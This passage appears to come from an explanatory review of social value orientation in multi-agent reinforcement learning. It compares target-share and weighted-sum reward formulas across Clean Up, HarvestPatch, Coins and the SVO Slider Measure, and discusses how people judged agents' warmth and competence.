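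The table applies the formula to two familiar pairs of payoffs, for an agent at 45°.

| Rewards (own, others' mean) | Observed angle | Gap from 45° | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 26.6° | 18.4° | 90.8 | 81.6 |
| 85, 85 | 45° | 0° | 85 | 85 |

The agent takes the 100 if w is 0.5 and the even split if w is 1. It switches at a w of about 0.81, where the penalty for 18.4° equals the 15 points it gives up by choosing the even split. Knowing an agent's θ is therefore little help in predicting its behavior unless w is known too, and if w is small enough, agents with any θ will act selfishly.

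The right size for w also depends on the scale of the game's payoffs. The observed angle depends only on the ratio of the two rewards, so if every payoff were ten times as large, the gap would still be 18.4°. But the agent would give up 150 points by choosing the even split, so it would need a w above 8.1 to choose it.

A target angle of 45° means equality between the agent's own reward and the others' mean reward. If the agent's reward stays at 85 while the others' mean rises from 85 to 100, the observed angle rises to 49.6° and the agent's utility falls. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* groups this formula with others that reward an agent when its partners gain, but this formula does so only while the observed angle is below the target.

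An angle computed from a single step would usually be 0°, 90° or undefined, so McKee, Gemp and colleagues used the running totals of reward from Hughes and colleagues. Each total is multiplied by a fixed factor at every step before any new reward is added. Suppose the factor is 0.95 and two agents each eat one apple, ten steps apart. When the second agent eats, its total is 1 and the first agent's is 0.60. The observed angles are then 31° for the second agent and 59° for the first, so both miss a 45° target by 14° although they have eaten the same amount.

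Running totals also leave out upcoming rewards. Mohamed and colleagues point out that an agent that has just cleaned the river in Clean Up looks badly off by this measure, even though apples will soon grow for it.

### Thirty agents and two games

Each population had 30 agents, and five of them played together in each episode. The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program, the critic, predicts reward and another, the actor, chooses actions.

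In uniform populations, every agent had the same θ, which was 0°, 45° or 90°. In heterogeneous populations, the agents' angles differed, with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°. The researchers also varied the spread around the mean.

The agents played one game about restraint and one about contributing. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) gives the regrowth rates for its version of the game. With at least three apples left in the patch, an eaten apple has a 2.5 percent chance of growing back at each step, so it takes 40 steps on average. With two left the average is 200 steps, and with one left it is 1,000, the length of a whole episode. An agent that eats the last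 apple in a patch, which the researchers call an endangered apple, gains one point, but the group loses all the apples the patch would have produced.

The other game was Clean Up. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode starts with slightly more waste in the river than it takes to stop all apple growth, so no agent can earn anything until at least one has left the orchard and cleaned.

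### High totals, unequal shares

Uniform populations of altruists did well by the usual measure, the total reward of all agents. They earned 1,552.7 in HarvestPatch and 563.8 in Clean Up. Heterogeneous populations with a mean of 75° earned far more in Clean Up, 1,938.5, the highest total in that game.

These totals seem to cover all 30 agents in a population instead of one group of five, because the paper's median returns would otherwise be far too low. If so, the average altruist earned about 52 in HarvestPatch and 19 in Clean Up, and the average agent in the 75° populations earned about 65 in Clean Up.

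The altruists' rewards were very unequal. The researchers measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all agents receive the same amount.

| Population | Mean θ | Equality in HarvestPatch | Equality in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Heterogeneous | 15° | 0.90 | 0.34 |
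| Heterogeneous | 30° | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Heterogeneous | 45° | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Heterogeneous | 60° | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Heterogeneous | 75° | 0.76 | 0.87 |

A population would score 0.29 if 29 percent of its agents split all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. Selfish agents, by contrast, divided the apples in HarvestPatch almost evenly.

A total can hide such differences, so McKee, Gemp and colleagues also compared median returns, which a few agents with very high returns cannot raise. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in heterogeneous populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (t(13.7) = 4.21, p < 0.001). In Clean Up, it averaged 14.4 in heterogeneous populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (t(35.9) = 2.43, p = 0.020).

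### Why altruists produce takers

In the uniform altruistic populations, every agent's target favored leaving the apples to the others, but some agents still had to eat them. Most agents worked for the group, and a few specialized in eating the apples that this work made possible, even though this went against their own targets.

The problem appears in a small invented game where two players each choose to clean a river or to eat. If one cleans and the other eats, the eater gets 4 and the cleaner gets 0. If both eat, the river stays dirty and each gets 1. If both clean, nobody eats and each gets 0.

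| Players | What they do | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | Both eat | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Two altruists | Both clean | 0, 0 | 0 |
| One altruist and one selfish player | One cleans, one eats | 0, 4 | 4 |

An altruist cleans because doing so never lowers the partner's payoff and raises it from 1 to 4 if the partner eats. Two altruists therefore both clean and end up worse off than two selfish players. Kelley and Thibaut noted in 1978 that in many games where both people have reason to be generous, once one acts for the other's benefit, the other does better by following their own given payoffs than by being generous in return. McKee, Gemp and colleagues quote this passage as a parallel to their own results.

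The target-share formula probably makes the split sharper. In a group of five agents, all at 90°, the most unequal outcome best satisfies the group's targets. If their rewards are equal, every observed angle is 45°, so each agent misses its target by 45° and the gaps total 225°. If one agent gets all the reward, that agent misses by 90° and the other four hit their targets exactly, so the gaps total 90°.

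A single altruist is also pushed toward one extreme or the other. The next table gives its utility when the others have earned 10 on average and w is 0.5.

| Own reward | Observed angle | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 63.4° | 13.3 | −8.3 |
| 10 | 45° | 22.5 | −12.5 |
| 30 | 18.4° | 35.8 | −5.8 |
| 60 | 9.5° | 40.3 | 19.7 |

An agent with nothing loses utility by eating a few apples, because the first ones move it quickly away from its target. An agent that already has far more than the others gains from almost every further apple, because the penalty cannot exceed 45. Utility is lowest between these two positions, which fits McKee, Gemp and colleagues' observation that the specialized agents got their utility mainly from meeting the target or mainly from apples, not both.

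The shape of the formula can't fully explain the specialization, because agents without it also specialize. Some of the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Clean Up had no target and just added a multiple of the others' mean reward to their own. The most productive group of these agents harvested 1,530 apples. The richest agent ate a third of them and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, and one of those two earned nothing for the whole run. In the same game, a group of inequity-averse agents harvested about 12 percent less but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

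### Restraint, spacing and cleaning

To see how θ affected individual behavior, McKee, Gemp and colleagues took one heterogeneous population for each game, with a mean angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, and recorded 100 episodes. The table's third column compares two agents whose angles are 15° apart, such as 67.5° and 82.5°.

| Measure | Change per degree of θ | Difference over 15° | p |
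|---|---|---|---|
| Observed angle, HarvestPatch | 1.51° | 23° | < 0.001 |
| Observed angle, Clean Up | 2.08° | 31° | < 0.001 |
| Restraint score, HarvestPatch | 0.0065 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Pollution cleaned per episode, Clean Up | 1.68 | 25 | 0.001 |
| Apples in view when leaving to clean, Clean Up | 0.028 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |

The restraint score is 1 for an agent that eats no endangered apples, and it falls more the more of them the agent eats and the earlier it eats them. Agents with a higher θ also kept farther from other agents in HarvestPatch (p = 0.016). This helps because a single agent can harvest a patch indefinitely, while several agents in the same patch can strip it before any of them has learned to stop.

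The last row concerns when agents leave to clean the river. A group that waits until the orchard is empty loses the apples that could have grown meanwhile. Agents with a higher θ were more likely to leave while they could still see apples. The effect was small, less than half an apple over 15°, but it did not shrink when the researchers controlled for how often each agent made the trip.

Small differences in θ were associated with larger differences in how reward was divided, since both slopes for the observed angle are above 1. This is probably because the agents' decisions depend on each other. Once the most altruistic agents are keeping the river clean, the others have less reason to help, so a slight difference in willingness to clean can grow into a division of labor.

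Observed angles nevertheless tended to be below the targets, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues concluded that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their orientations suggested. At least part of this shortfall is mathematically unavoidable. If no reward is negative, the observed angles in a group of five can average at most 72°, which happens when one agent gets all the reward (0°) and the other four get none (90°). When rewards are equal, the average is 45°. A group whose targets average 75° must therefore fall short on average, however unselfish its agents are.

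The same limit applies to people only if they all allocate within one closed group. In a decomposed game, each person can give a stranger more than they keep, whatever the others choose, so everyone who takes the test can be an altruist. In a group that shares one supply of apples, some members can earn less than average only if others earn more.

### Diversity or the average angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues attribute the higher medians to diversity, but the populations they compared also differed in average angle. They tested uniform populations at 0°, 45° and 90° and heterogeneous ones at means from 15° to 75°. Only the uniform average therefore includes the two extremes, selfish populations, whose agents have no reason to clean, and altruistic ones, in which a minority takes most of the reward.

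The uniform and heterogeneous populations share only one mean angle, 45°. At that angle, the uniform populations were slightly more equal in HarvestPatch (0.97 against 0.95) and clearly more equal in Clean Up (0.54 against 0.38). The heterogeneous populations did best in Clean Up at mean angles of 60° and 75°, but no uniform population had either angle.

The 75° populations may thus have succeeded for a simpler reason than diversity. An agent at 90° meets its target only by earning nothing. An agent at 75° meets it when the others earn, on average, about 3.7 times as much as it does, so it has reason both to eat some apples and to clean. Uniform populations at 75° might have done as well as heterogeneous ones, and training some would have settled the question.

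More direct evidence comes from comparing heterogeneous populations with wider and narrower spreads of angles. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread seemed to raise the median slightly when the mean angle was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). In Clean Up, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.30). In both games, the median was highest in populations with a high mean angle.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues confirmed in a follow-up that different targets make agents behave differently. They trained populations of four agents in HarvestPatch and estimated the chance that two of them would choose different actions in the same situation. The chance was 0.37 when the targets were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and 0.30 when all four were 45°. Both populations have a mean target of 45°, so the difference must come from the spread of the targets. But the chance was also 0.30 for agents with no social term,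 which suggests that most of the variety came from each agent learning separately.

Varied behavior does not by itself raise rewards in this game. In another experiment without a social term, McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained populations of one to eight agents. The larger populations behaved more diversely, but agents from populations of eight earned 184 on average and those trained only with copies of themselves earned 192, a difference well within the noise. If heterogeneous orientations help, it is probably because particular orientations lead agents to do useful things, such as cleaning early or sparing the last apple.

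The comparison also depends on w, which McKee, Gemp and colleagues tuned using only altruistic populations. This makes the Clean Up result more impressive in one respect, because the heterogeneous populations beat the altruists at a setting chosen for altruists. But the comparison is less fair to the uniform populations at 45°, which might have done better with a w tuned for them, since a penalty strong enough to move an agent at 90° may be too weak or too strong for one at 45°.

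The behavioral results are based on more limited evidence. The researchers chose the two populations at random from those that had performed well, and each came from a single training run. Another run might have produced different habits, such as taking turns at the river. With a mean angle of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, very few agents would have been near 45° and almost none near 0°. The slopes therefore describe differences among strongly altruistic agents and may not apply to differences between prosocial and individualistic ones.

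Most people belong to one of those two types. If each person in Murphy and colleagues' sample had the ideal angle for their type, the mean would be about 26°. The heterogeneous populations closest to that mean, at 30°, had an equality score of only 0.40 in Clean Up, less than half the score of the 75° populations. The benefits that McKee, Gemp and colleagues found in Clean Up come mostly from populations far more altruistic than any that psychologists have measured.

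Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that evolution may select for heterogeneous orientations because diverse populations do so well. However, within the two populations they examined, agents with a higher θ tended to have higher observed angles, meaning they earned less relative to their partners. Selection among individuals would then favor a lower θ and reduce the high average θ that made these populations productive, unless competition between groups were strong enough to offset it.

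## 2022: the angle as a weight, and how the two formulas differ

In 2022, McKee, Bai and Fiske dropped the penalty and gave θ back the role it had in Griesinger and Livingston's model. Each of their agents maximizes the weighted sum

U = s cos θ + o sin θ

where s is the agent's own reward and o is the mean reward of the others. There is no w, so θ alone sets how much the others count.

In their appendix, McKee, Bai and Fiske call this a "new implementation" of the 2020 idea, and use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. At the computational level, the aim is to widen self-interest to include a group's interests. At the algorithmic level, an angle represents how reward is divided between the agent and the others. At the implementation level, a program turns that angle into a number the agent can maximize. They say they changed only the implementation.

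If that were right, agents with the same θ should make similar choices under either formula. The comparisons below are calculated directly from the formulas and are not findings from either paper. They treat each choice as a single allocation and ignore the running totals that the 2020 agents used. A "strongly weighted" target means that w is large enough for the agent to minimize the gap between its target and the observed angle first, and to use its own reward only to break ties.

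### Coins of two colors

McKee, Bai and Fiske trained agents at 0° and 45° to play Coins, a two-player game that they later used in experiments with people. Each player has a color, and coins in both colors appear around a small room. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, that player loses 2.

A weighted-sum agent values a coin in the other player's color at cos θ − 2 sin θ, which is 1 at 0°, changes sign at about 26.6°, and is −0.71 at 45°. In training, the agents at 0° took coins of both colors, and the pair's total reward stayed around zero. The payoffs imply this, because taking a coin in one's own color adds 1 to the total, taking one in the other player's color subtracts 1, and the two colors are equally common. The agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and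 the total rose.

For two of the three experiments with people, the researchers added 2 to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. The table shows how an agent at 0° would value each coin before and after this change.

| Coin | Payoffs (own, other's) | Weighted sum at 0° | Observed angle | Gap from a 0° target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own color, original payoffs | 1, 0 | 1 | 0° | 0° |
| Other's color, original payoffs | 1, −2 | 1 | −63.4° | 63.4° |
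| Own color, raised payoffs | 3, 2 | 3 | 33.7° | 33.7° |
| Other's color, raised payoffs | 3, 0 | 3 | 0° | 0° |

The weighted-sum agent has no preference between the colors in either version. The target-share agent prefers coins in its own color under the original payoffs, because harming the other player would take it below its target. Under the raised payoffs it prefers the other player's coins, because taking its own would leave the other player with too much. Adding the same constant to every payoff therefore turns a considerate agent into a harmful one, although it counts as individualistic in both versions.

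At 45° the formulas agree. An agent using either formula prefers coins of its own color in both versions, so an experimenter who looked only at the prosocial agents in Coins might miss the change in formula.

### The size of a reward and its division

The formulas differ most when one option is better for everyone. Suppose an agent at 90° can choose either 10 for itself and 10 for the other player, or 0 for itself and 5 for the other.

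| Payoffs (own, other's) | Weighted sum at 90° | Gap from a 90° target | Target-share utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10 | 45° | 10 − 45w |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 0° | 0 |

The weighted-sum agent chooses 10 each, because that gives the other player more. The target-share agent chooses 0 for itself and 5 for the other player if w is above about 0.22. It gives up 10 points and leaves the other player with 5 fewer, just to reduce its own share to zero. It's hard to describe this as taking the other player's interests into account, which both formulas were supposed to do.

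McKee, Gemp and colleagues set w to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up. If those weights apply per degree, their altruists would have kept the 10 each in this example. With payoffs one-fifth as large, they would have chosen 0 and 1 over 2 and 2, because the penalty for a 45° gap does not shrink with the rewards.

Both formulas still depend on the gap between the observed angle φ and θ. In Griesinger and Livingston's geometry, the weighted sum equals v cos(φ − θ), where v is the distance of the payoffs from zero. The weighted sum thus multiplies v by how well the direction of the payoffs matches θ, while the target-share formula subtracts a penalty for a poor match.

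When every option is equally far from zero, v is constant, and the option whose angle is closest to θ scores highest under both formulas if the target is strongly weighted. All the options on the Ring Measure lie on a circle around zero, so that measure could not distinguish the two kinds of agent, provided the program takes the signs of the payoffs into account. If it used only their ratio, equal losses would satisfy a 45° target as well as equal gains, but a weighted-sum agent at 45° always prefers the gains.

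Timing also matters less for a weighted-sum agent. If two agents at 45° each eat an apple, each apple adds 0.71 to the utility of both, whether they eat at the same moment or ten steps apart (ignoring the usual discounting of later rewards). The designer can add up the utilities from each step. Madhushani and colleagues used the same formula in 2023 without the running totals that a target-share agent needs.

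θ now acts as a weight on the two players' rewards, although both papers still describe it as a target for how reward is distributed. For example, a weighted-sum agent at 45° prefers 50 for itself and 150 for the other player to 85 each, because the total is 200 instead of 170. The observed angle is then 71.6°, whereas 85 each would have given 45°.

### Seven possible scores on the slider

The SVO Slider Measure gives another way to compare the formulas, because a program can answer its six main items as a person can. A program that maximizes a weighted sum of the two payoffs picks one end of each item's line of options, unless the options tie exactly.

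As θ rises from the competitive side, the chooser switches once on each item from one end to the other. Murphy and colleagues calculated the scores for the ideal types, and the same method gives a score for every other angle.

| θ at which the answer changes | Item | Old choice (own, other's) | New choice | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | | | | −16.26° |
| −23.2° | 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | −7.82° |
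| 0° | 1 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 | 7.82° |
| 22.4° | 4 | 85, 15 | 50, 100 | 28.6° |
| 23.2° | 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 37.09° |
| 45° | 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 52.91° |
| 66.8° | 3 | 85, 85 | 50, 100 | 61.39° |

Apart from exact ties, these seven scores are the only possible ones. Two of the changes are less than a degree apart. On item 4, if the chooser switches from 85/15 to 50/100, the chooser loses 35 and the other person gains 85, so the switch is worthwhile when tan θ is above 35/85, or θ is above 22.4°. On item 6, the threshold for switching from 100/50 to 85/85 is 23.2°.

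At 20°, the chooser's six answers total 555 for themselves and 335 for the other person. Subtracting 50 from the averages, 92.5 and 55.83, leaves 42.5 and 5.83, which gives a score of 7.82°. After the change on item 4, the totals are 520 and 420 and the score is 28.6°. After the change on item 6, the totals are 505 and 455 and the score is 37.09°.

Raising θ from 22° to 24° therefore raises the score by 29° and moves the chooser from the individualistic category to well inside the prosocial one, while raising θ from 1° to 22° does not change the score. Even for someone who follows the weighted-sum formula perfectly, the score shows only which of seven intervals contains θ.

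The steps are slightly less sharp in the printed version, which offers nine allocations per item, rounded to whole points. Near a threshold, the rounding can make a middle option slightly better than both ends. Between about 22.1° and 23.2°, for example, the best choice on item 4 is 68 points for oneself and 58 for the other person. In the printed version, the rise from 7.82° to 37.09° therefore happens in several smaller steps between about 20° and 27°.

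McKee, Bai and Fiske used two angles, 0° and 45°. Both produce exact ties between options, so these agents have the same ranges of possible scores as the ideal individualist and the joint-gain maximizer, respectively. Where an agent falls within its range depends on how the program breaks ties.

### The same angles as targets

A strongly weighted target produces quite different answers. The next table shows how both kinds of chooser score on a continuous slider, at the fixed angles and population means from the 2020 experiments.

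| θ | Score with the weighted-sum formula | Score with a strongly weighted target |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −7.82° to 7.82° | −16.26° |
| 15° | 7.82° | −10.9° |
| 30° | 37.09° | 9.1° |
| 45° | 37.09° to 52.91° | 36.6° (37.48° in the printed version) |
| 60° | 52.91° | 56.7° |
| 75° | 61.39° | 61.39° |
| 90° | 61.39° | 61.39° |

A chooser with a slider angle of 30° counts as prosocial, but one with a target reward angle of 30° counts as individualistic. This is because the slider's angle is measured from the point where each person gets 50, while the observed reward angle is measured from zero. The individualistic allocation, 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other person, is at 0° on the slider's circle but at 26.6° measured from zero. A target of 30° is only slightly more generous than that. On item 1, a chooser with this target keeps 85 and gives the other person only 49 of a possible 85,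 because 49/85 is the tangent of 30°.

A target of 0° produces the ideal competitor's score. Every allocation on the six items gives the other person something, so the chooser can't reach its target and gets as close as it can by keeping the other person's share low. On item 1 it gives the other person 15 instead of 85, although giving 85 would not reduce its own points. This happens for any w above zero. If w is above about 0.91 per degree, the chooser also gives up 15 of its own points on item 2, picking 85 for itself and 15 for the other person over 100 and 50. People with the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' data, 7.82°, give the other person 85 on item 1.

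At 45°, the target-share chooser picks the most equal allocation on every item, so it gets the same score as the inequality-averse chooser. In the printed version, that score falls within the joint-gain maximizer's range.

The nine secondary items separate the two kinds of chooser. One item offers a range of splits, from 100 for oneself and 70 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. A weighted-sum chooser at 45° takes the first split, which has the highest total, 170. A chooser with a strongly weighted 45° target takes 81.25 each, a total of 162.5. Compared with the first split, it gives up 18.75 and the other person gains 11.25. On Murphy and colleagues' index, the weighted-sum chooser scores 1 (pure joint gain) and the target-share chooser scores 0 (pure equality).

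An agent with a 45° target needs a w above about 1.4 per degree to choose equality on all six main items. On the secondary items it needs a w above about 2.8, because the most selfish allocation on some of them is only 3° from equality. With a w of 2, the agent would look like a pure equality seeker on the main items and a mixed type on the secondary items.

The two 90° choosers both score 61.39° on the slider because they make the same choice on every item. They disagree only when the more generous-looking division leaves both people worse off, and no slider item includes such a choice. An example is the choice between 10 each and a split of 0 for the chooser and 5 for the other person.

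The change of formula thus made an agent set to 45° maximize joint gain instead of seeking equality, although it was still labeled "prosocial". The new formula is a different rule, not just a new implementation of the old one, because the two give different answers at every angle below 75° in the table.

### Adding equality to the weighted sum

A designer who wants equality does not have to use a target. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* starts from a weighted sum and adds a second parameter, ρ, in a form that economists use for production and consumption:

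U = (αs^ρ + (1 − α)o^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, and in the limit the agent cares only about whichever player has less. (The paper describes agents with ρ = 0 as indifferent to inequality, but by its own formula that is true only at ρ = 1.)

With any α between 0 and 1, this agent prefers 10 each to 0 and 5. It also lets the other player gain when its own payoff stays the same. Offered 100 each or 100 for itself and 150 for the other player, it takes the second option at any finite ρ, while an agent with a 45° target takes the first. It can therefore favor equal division without preferring to reduce anyone's payoff. The slider would not reveal this difference either, because only one item lets the other person gain without changing the chooser's own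 payoff, and that item stops at 85 each.

The paper compares these agents with ordinary joint-gain maximizers in a two-player version of Clean Up where half of all attempts to clean the river fail. The joint-gain maximizers received the average of both players' rewards, which ranks outcomes the same way as a weighted sum at 45°. In all ten training runs, one of them cleaned and the other collected apples. Their equality score was 0.06, where 0 means that one player gets everything. Among agents with the extra parameter, both players cleaned in nine of ten runs, the equality score was 0.77, and the total reward was about 70 percent higher.

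Agents that maximize joint gain are not penalized for an unequal split, so their low equality score is expected. But their low total is a failure of learning, because maximizing the total was their objective and they got stuck well short of what was possible. The difference between them and the other agents can't all be attributed to equality, because the other agents also put more weight on their partner's reward (0.7 instead of 0.5) and applied their formula to future rewards.

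A second experiment in the same paper better isolates the equality parameter, ρ. With α fixed at 0.3, lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made both the rewards and the cleaning more equal, with no significant change in how much cleaning the pair did. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum with an angle of 66.8°. So even agents that gave more weight to their partner's reward than to their own divided the work less evenly when they had no preference for equality.

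### Human scores that no weight explains

The seven scores allow a rough check of how many people choose as the weighted-sum formula predicts. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, gave the six main items to participants recruited online in June and July 2025. Each participant had a one-in-ten chance of being paid according to their choices. Participants then played a game in which two people take turns deciding whether to stop and keep the larger share of a growing sum. If neither player ever stopped, both got nothing in one version (164 participants) and an equal split in the other (162 participants).

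*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) lists the most common scores in this sample, rounded to whole degrees. Only three had a frequency above 5 percent.

| Rounded score | Share of participants | Exact scores that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 8° | 9% | 7.82°, from any weighted-sum chooser between 0° and 22.4° |
| 35° | 15% | 34.9°, from nearly equal choices (among others) |
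| 37° | 14% | 37.09°, from a weighted-sum chooser between 23.2° and 45°, or 37.48°, from an equality seeker |

The seven weighted-sum scores round to −16, −8, 8, 29, 37, 53 and 61. Scores of 8 and 37 together account for 23 percent of the sample, and each of the other five accounts for at most 5 percent. So at most 48 percent of participants had a score on the list, and some of those who scored 37 may have been equality seekers. Most of the remaining participants could still be roughly following the formula and making small mistakes.

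The group at 35 is harder to explain as scattered mistakes, because it is the largest of all. No θ produces a score that rounds to 35, even with the rounded options in the printed version. A nearly equal set of choices does:

| Item | Choice (own, other's) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 68, 58 |
| 5 | 75, 75 |
| 6 | 85, 85 |

The totals are 498 and 438, so the averages are 83 and 73. Subtracting 50 leaves 33 and 23, and the angle is 34.9°. These answers differ from the inequality-averse chooser's only on item 4, whose options run from 50 and 100 to 85 and 15. The most equal option is 63 and 68, which leaves the chooser 5 behind. The next option, 68 and 58, puts the chooser 10 ahead.

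Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes but would rather be ahead than behind could easily prefer 68 and 58. The envy-and-guilt formula that Hughes and colleagues took from Fehr and Schmidt predicts these six choices for anyone whose guilt weight is between about 0.52 and 1 and whose envy weight is at least as large as their guilt weight.

This is consistent with equality seeking but doesn't prove it, because other sets of answers also round to 35. For example, a weighted-sum chooser at 30° should score 37.09°, but would score 34.6° if they moved one step from the end of item 4, choosing 54 and 89 instead of 50 and 100. The six individual answers would distinguish this person from an equality seeker, who chooses 75 each on item 5 where the weighted-sum chooser chooses 100 and 50. The secondary items would provide a stronger test.

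Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum to how people played the game. In their model, players value their own payoff plus δ times the other player's, and they imitate players who do better than average. The best fit was δ = 0.1 for the version that ends with nothing and δ = 0.4 for the version that ends in an equal split. These weights correspond to angles of about 5.7° and 21.8°, and someone with either angle would score 7.82° on the slider.

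The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so a fourfold difference in concern for others is unlikely. A simpler explanation is that many people wanted to reach the equal split. The model has no term for equality, so only a higher δ could explain their willingness to keep going.

### The prosocial angle in larger groups

With two players, an agent at 45° maximizes the total. In larger groups it does not, because the formula uses the mean of the others' rewards. With n players, the mean divides the sum of the others' rewards by n − 1, so the weight on each other player's reward is sin θ/(n − 1). This equals the weight on the agent's own reward, cos θ, when

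tan θ = n − 1

| Players | θ at which an agent maximizes the total | Weight on each other player at 45°, relative to own weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 1 |
| 3 | 63.4° | 0.5 |
| 5 | 76.0° | 0.25 |
| 10 | 83.7° | 0.11 |

In a group of five, an agent at 45° will take 1 point for itself even if each of the other four loses 0.9, which leaves the group 2.6 points worse off overall. The agent gives the other four together the same weight as itself. This is one possible meaning of "prosocial", but it is different from maximizing the group's total.

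Madhushani and colleagues trained weighted-sum agents in a five-player game where this matters. A red mushroom gives 1 to the player who eats it, a green one gives 2/5 to all five players, and a blue one gives 3/4 to each player except the eater. (The paper's wording could also mean that 2/5 and 3/4 are totals for the group, but then red mushrooms would be best for everyone and there would be no dilemma.)

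| Mushroom | Eater's reward | Mean reward of the others | Group total | Value at 45° | Value at 76° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

If only immediate reward counts, an agent at 45° ranks the mushrooms in the opposite order from their total reward to the group. The preferred mushroom changes from red to blue at about 53°. Regrowth could change this, because green and blue mushrooms produce more new mushrooms than red ones, but they also take longer to digest.

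Madhushani and colleagues used angles of −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90° in this game. The agents with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and sometimes orange ones, which destroy red mushrooms and reduce the eater's reward by 0.1. The agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms. No agent had an angle between 0° and 53°, but one at the standard prosocial setting of 45° might well have behaved more like the selfish agents.

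The 76° figure does not explain the 2020 experiments, in which groups of five played Clean Up and the populations with a mean angle of 75° earned by far the most. Those agents used the target-share formula. Doubling everyone's reward leaves the observed angle unchanged, so no target makes such an agent maximize the total. The success of those populations has to come from how agents with targets near 75° divided the work. Training weighted-sum agents at 45°, 60°, 76° and 90° in the same game would show whether the total also peaks near 76° when θ is a weight.

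## 2022 to 2023: how human and artificial partners respond

Partners see only an agent's behavior, not its angle. McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play Coins with agents at 0° and 45° to find out how the players judged each agent and whether they wanted to play with it again. In 2023, Madhushani and colleagues trained a selfish learner with partner agents at several angles.

### Playing Coins with people

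Under the original payoffs, an agent that takes a coin in its partner's color receives a reward of 1, and the partner receives −2. Taking that coin therefore lowers a weighted-sum agent's total reward when its social value orientation angle is above about 26.6°.

That figure applies if the coin would otherwise stay on the floor. If the partner would have collected it, taking it leaves the partner worse off by 3, because they lose 2 and miss out on 1. The threshold is then tan θ = 1/3, or about 18.4°. The experiments used 0°, which is below both thresholds, and 45°, which is above both.

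In their second and third experiments, McKee, Bai and Fiske added 2 to every payoff. They say this preserves the dilemma, and it does for coins that one player or the other will collect, where the threshold is still 18.4°. But a coin that nobody collects still gives both players nothing, while collecting it now earns a player 3 without reducing the partner's score. An agent at any angle from 0° up to 90° should therefore take it. The agents seem to have trained only on the original payoffs, so they probably kept leaving such coins alone.

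The researchers also wanted the agents to differ in skill, so they made two of the four erratic by giving each move a 50 percent chance of being random. With five possible moves, about one random move in five matches the intended one, so the agent's action changed about 40 percent of the time.

Each game lasted a minute, during which about 18 coins appeared, half in each color. Afterward, people rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score, apparently on a scale from 0 to 4. In the first two experiments, people played 12 games and said after every second game which of their last two partners they preferred. In the third, people played one game with an agent, then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Participants earned money for their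 points throughout.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| Payoffs | Original | Raised by 2 | Raised by 2 |
| Mean warmth, agents at 45° | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Mean warmth, agents at 0° | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mean competence, steady agents | 2.53 | 2.49 | 2.75 |
| Mean competence, erratic agents | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
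| Odds ratio for preferring a warmer agent | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for preferring a more competent agent | 0.78 | 0.81 | Not significant |
| Variation in preferences explained by warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |
| Variation in preferences explained by the person's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |

The angle had a large effect on perceived warmth in all three experiments. In the third, each additional point of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.10, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 68 percent. Participants rated agents at 45° an average of 1.35 points warmer than agents at 0°, which by the same estimate would raise a 50 percent chance to about 73 percent.

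### Warmth and score as predictors

People's ratings of the agents predicted their preferences better than their own scores in the game did, but the study's design favored the ratings. The screen showed the last three coin collections and no running total, so people had only a rough idea of how well they had done with each partner. They also rated the agent shortly before stating a preference or making a choice. Someone who liked an agent would probably have called it warm and also chosen it.

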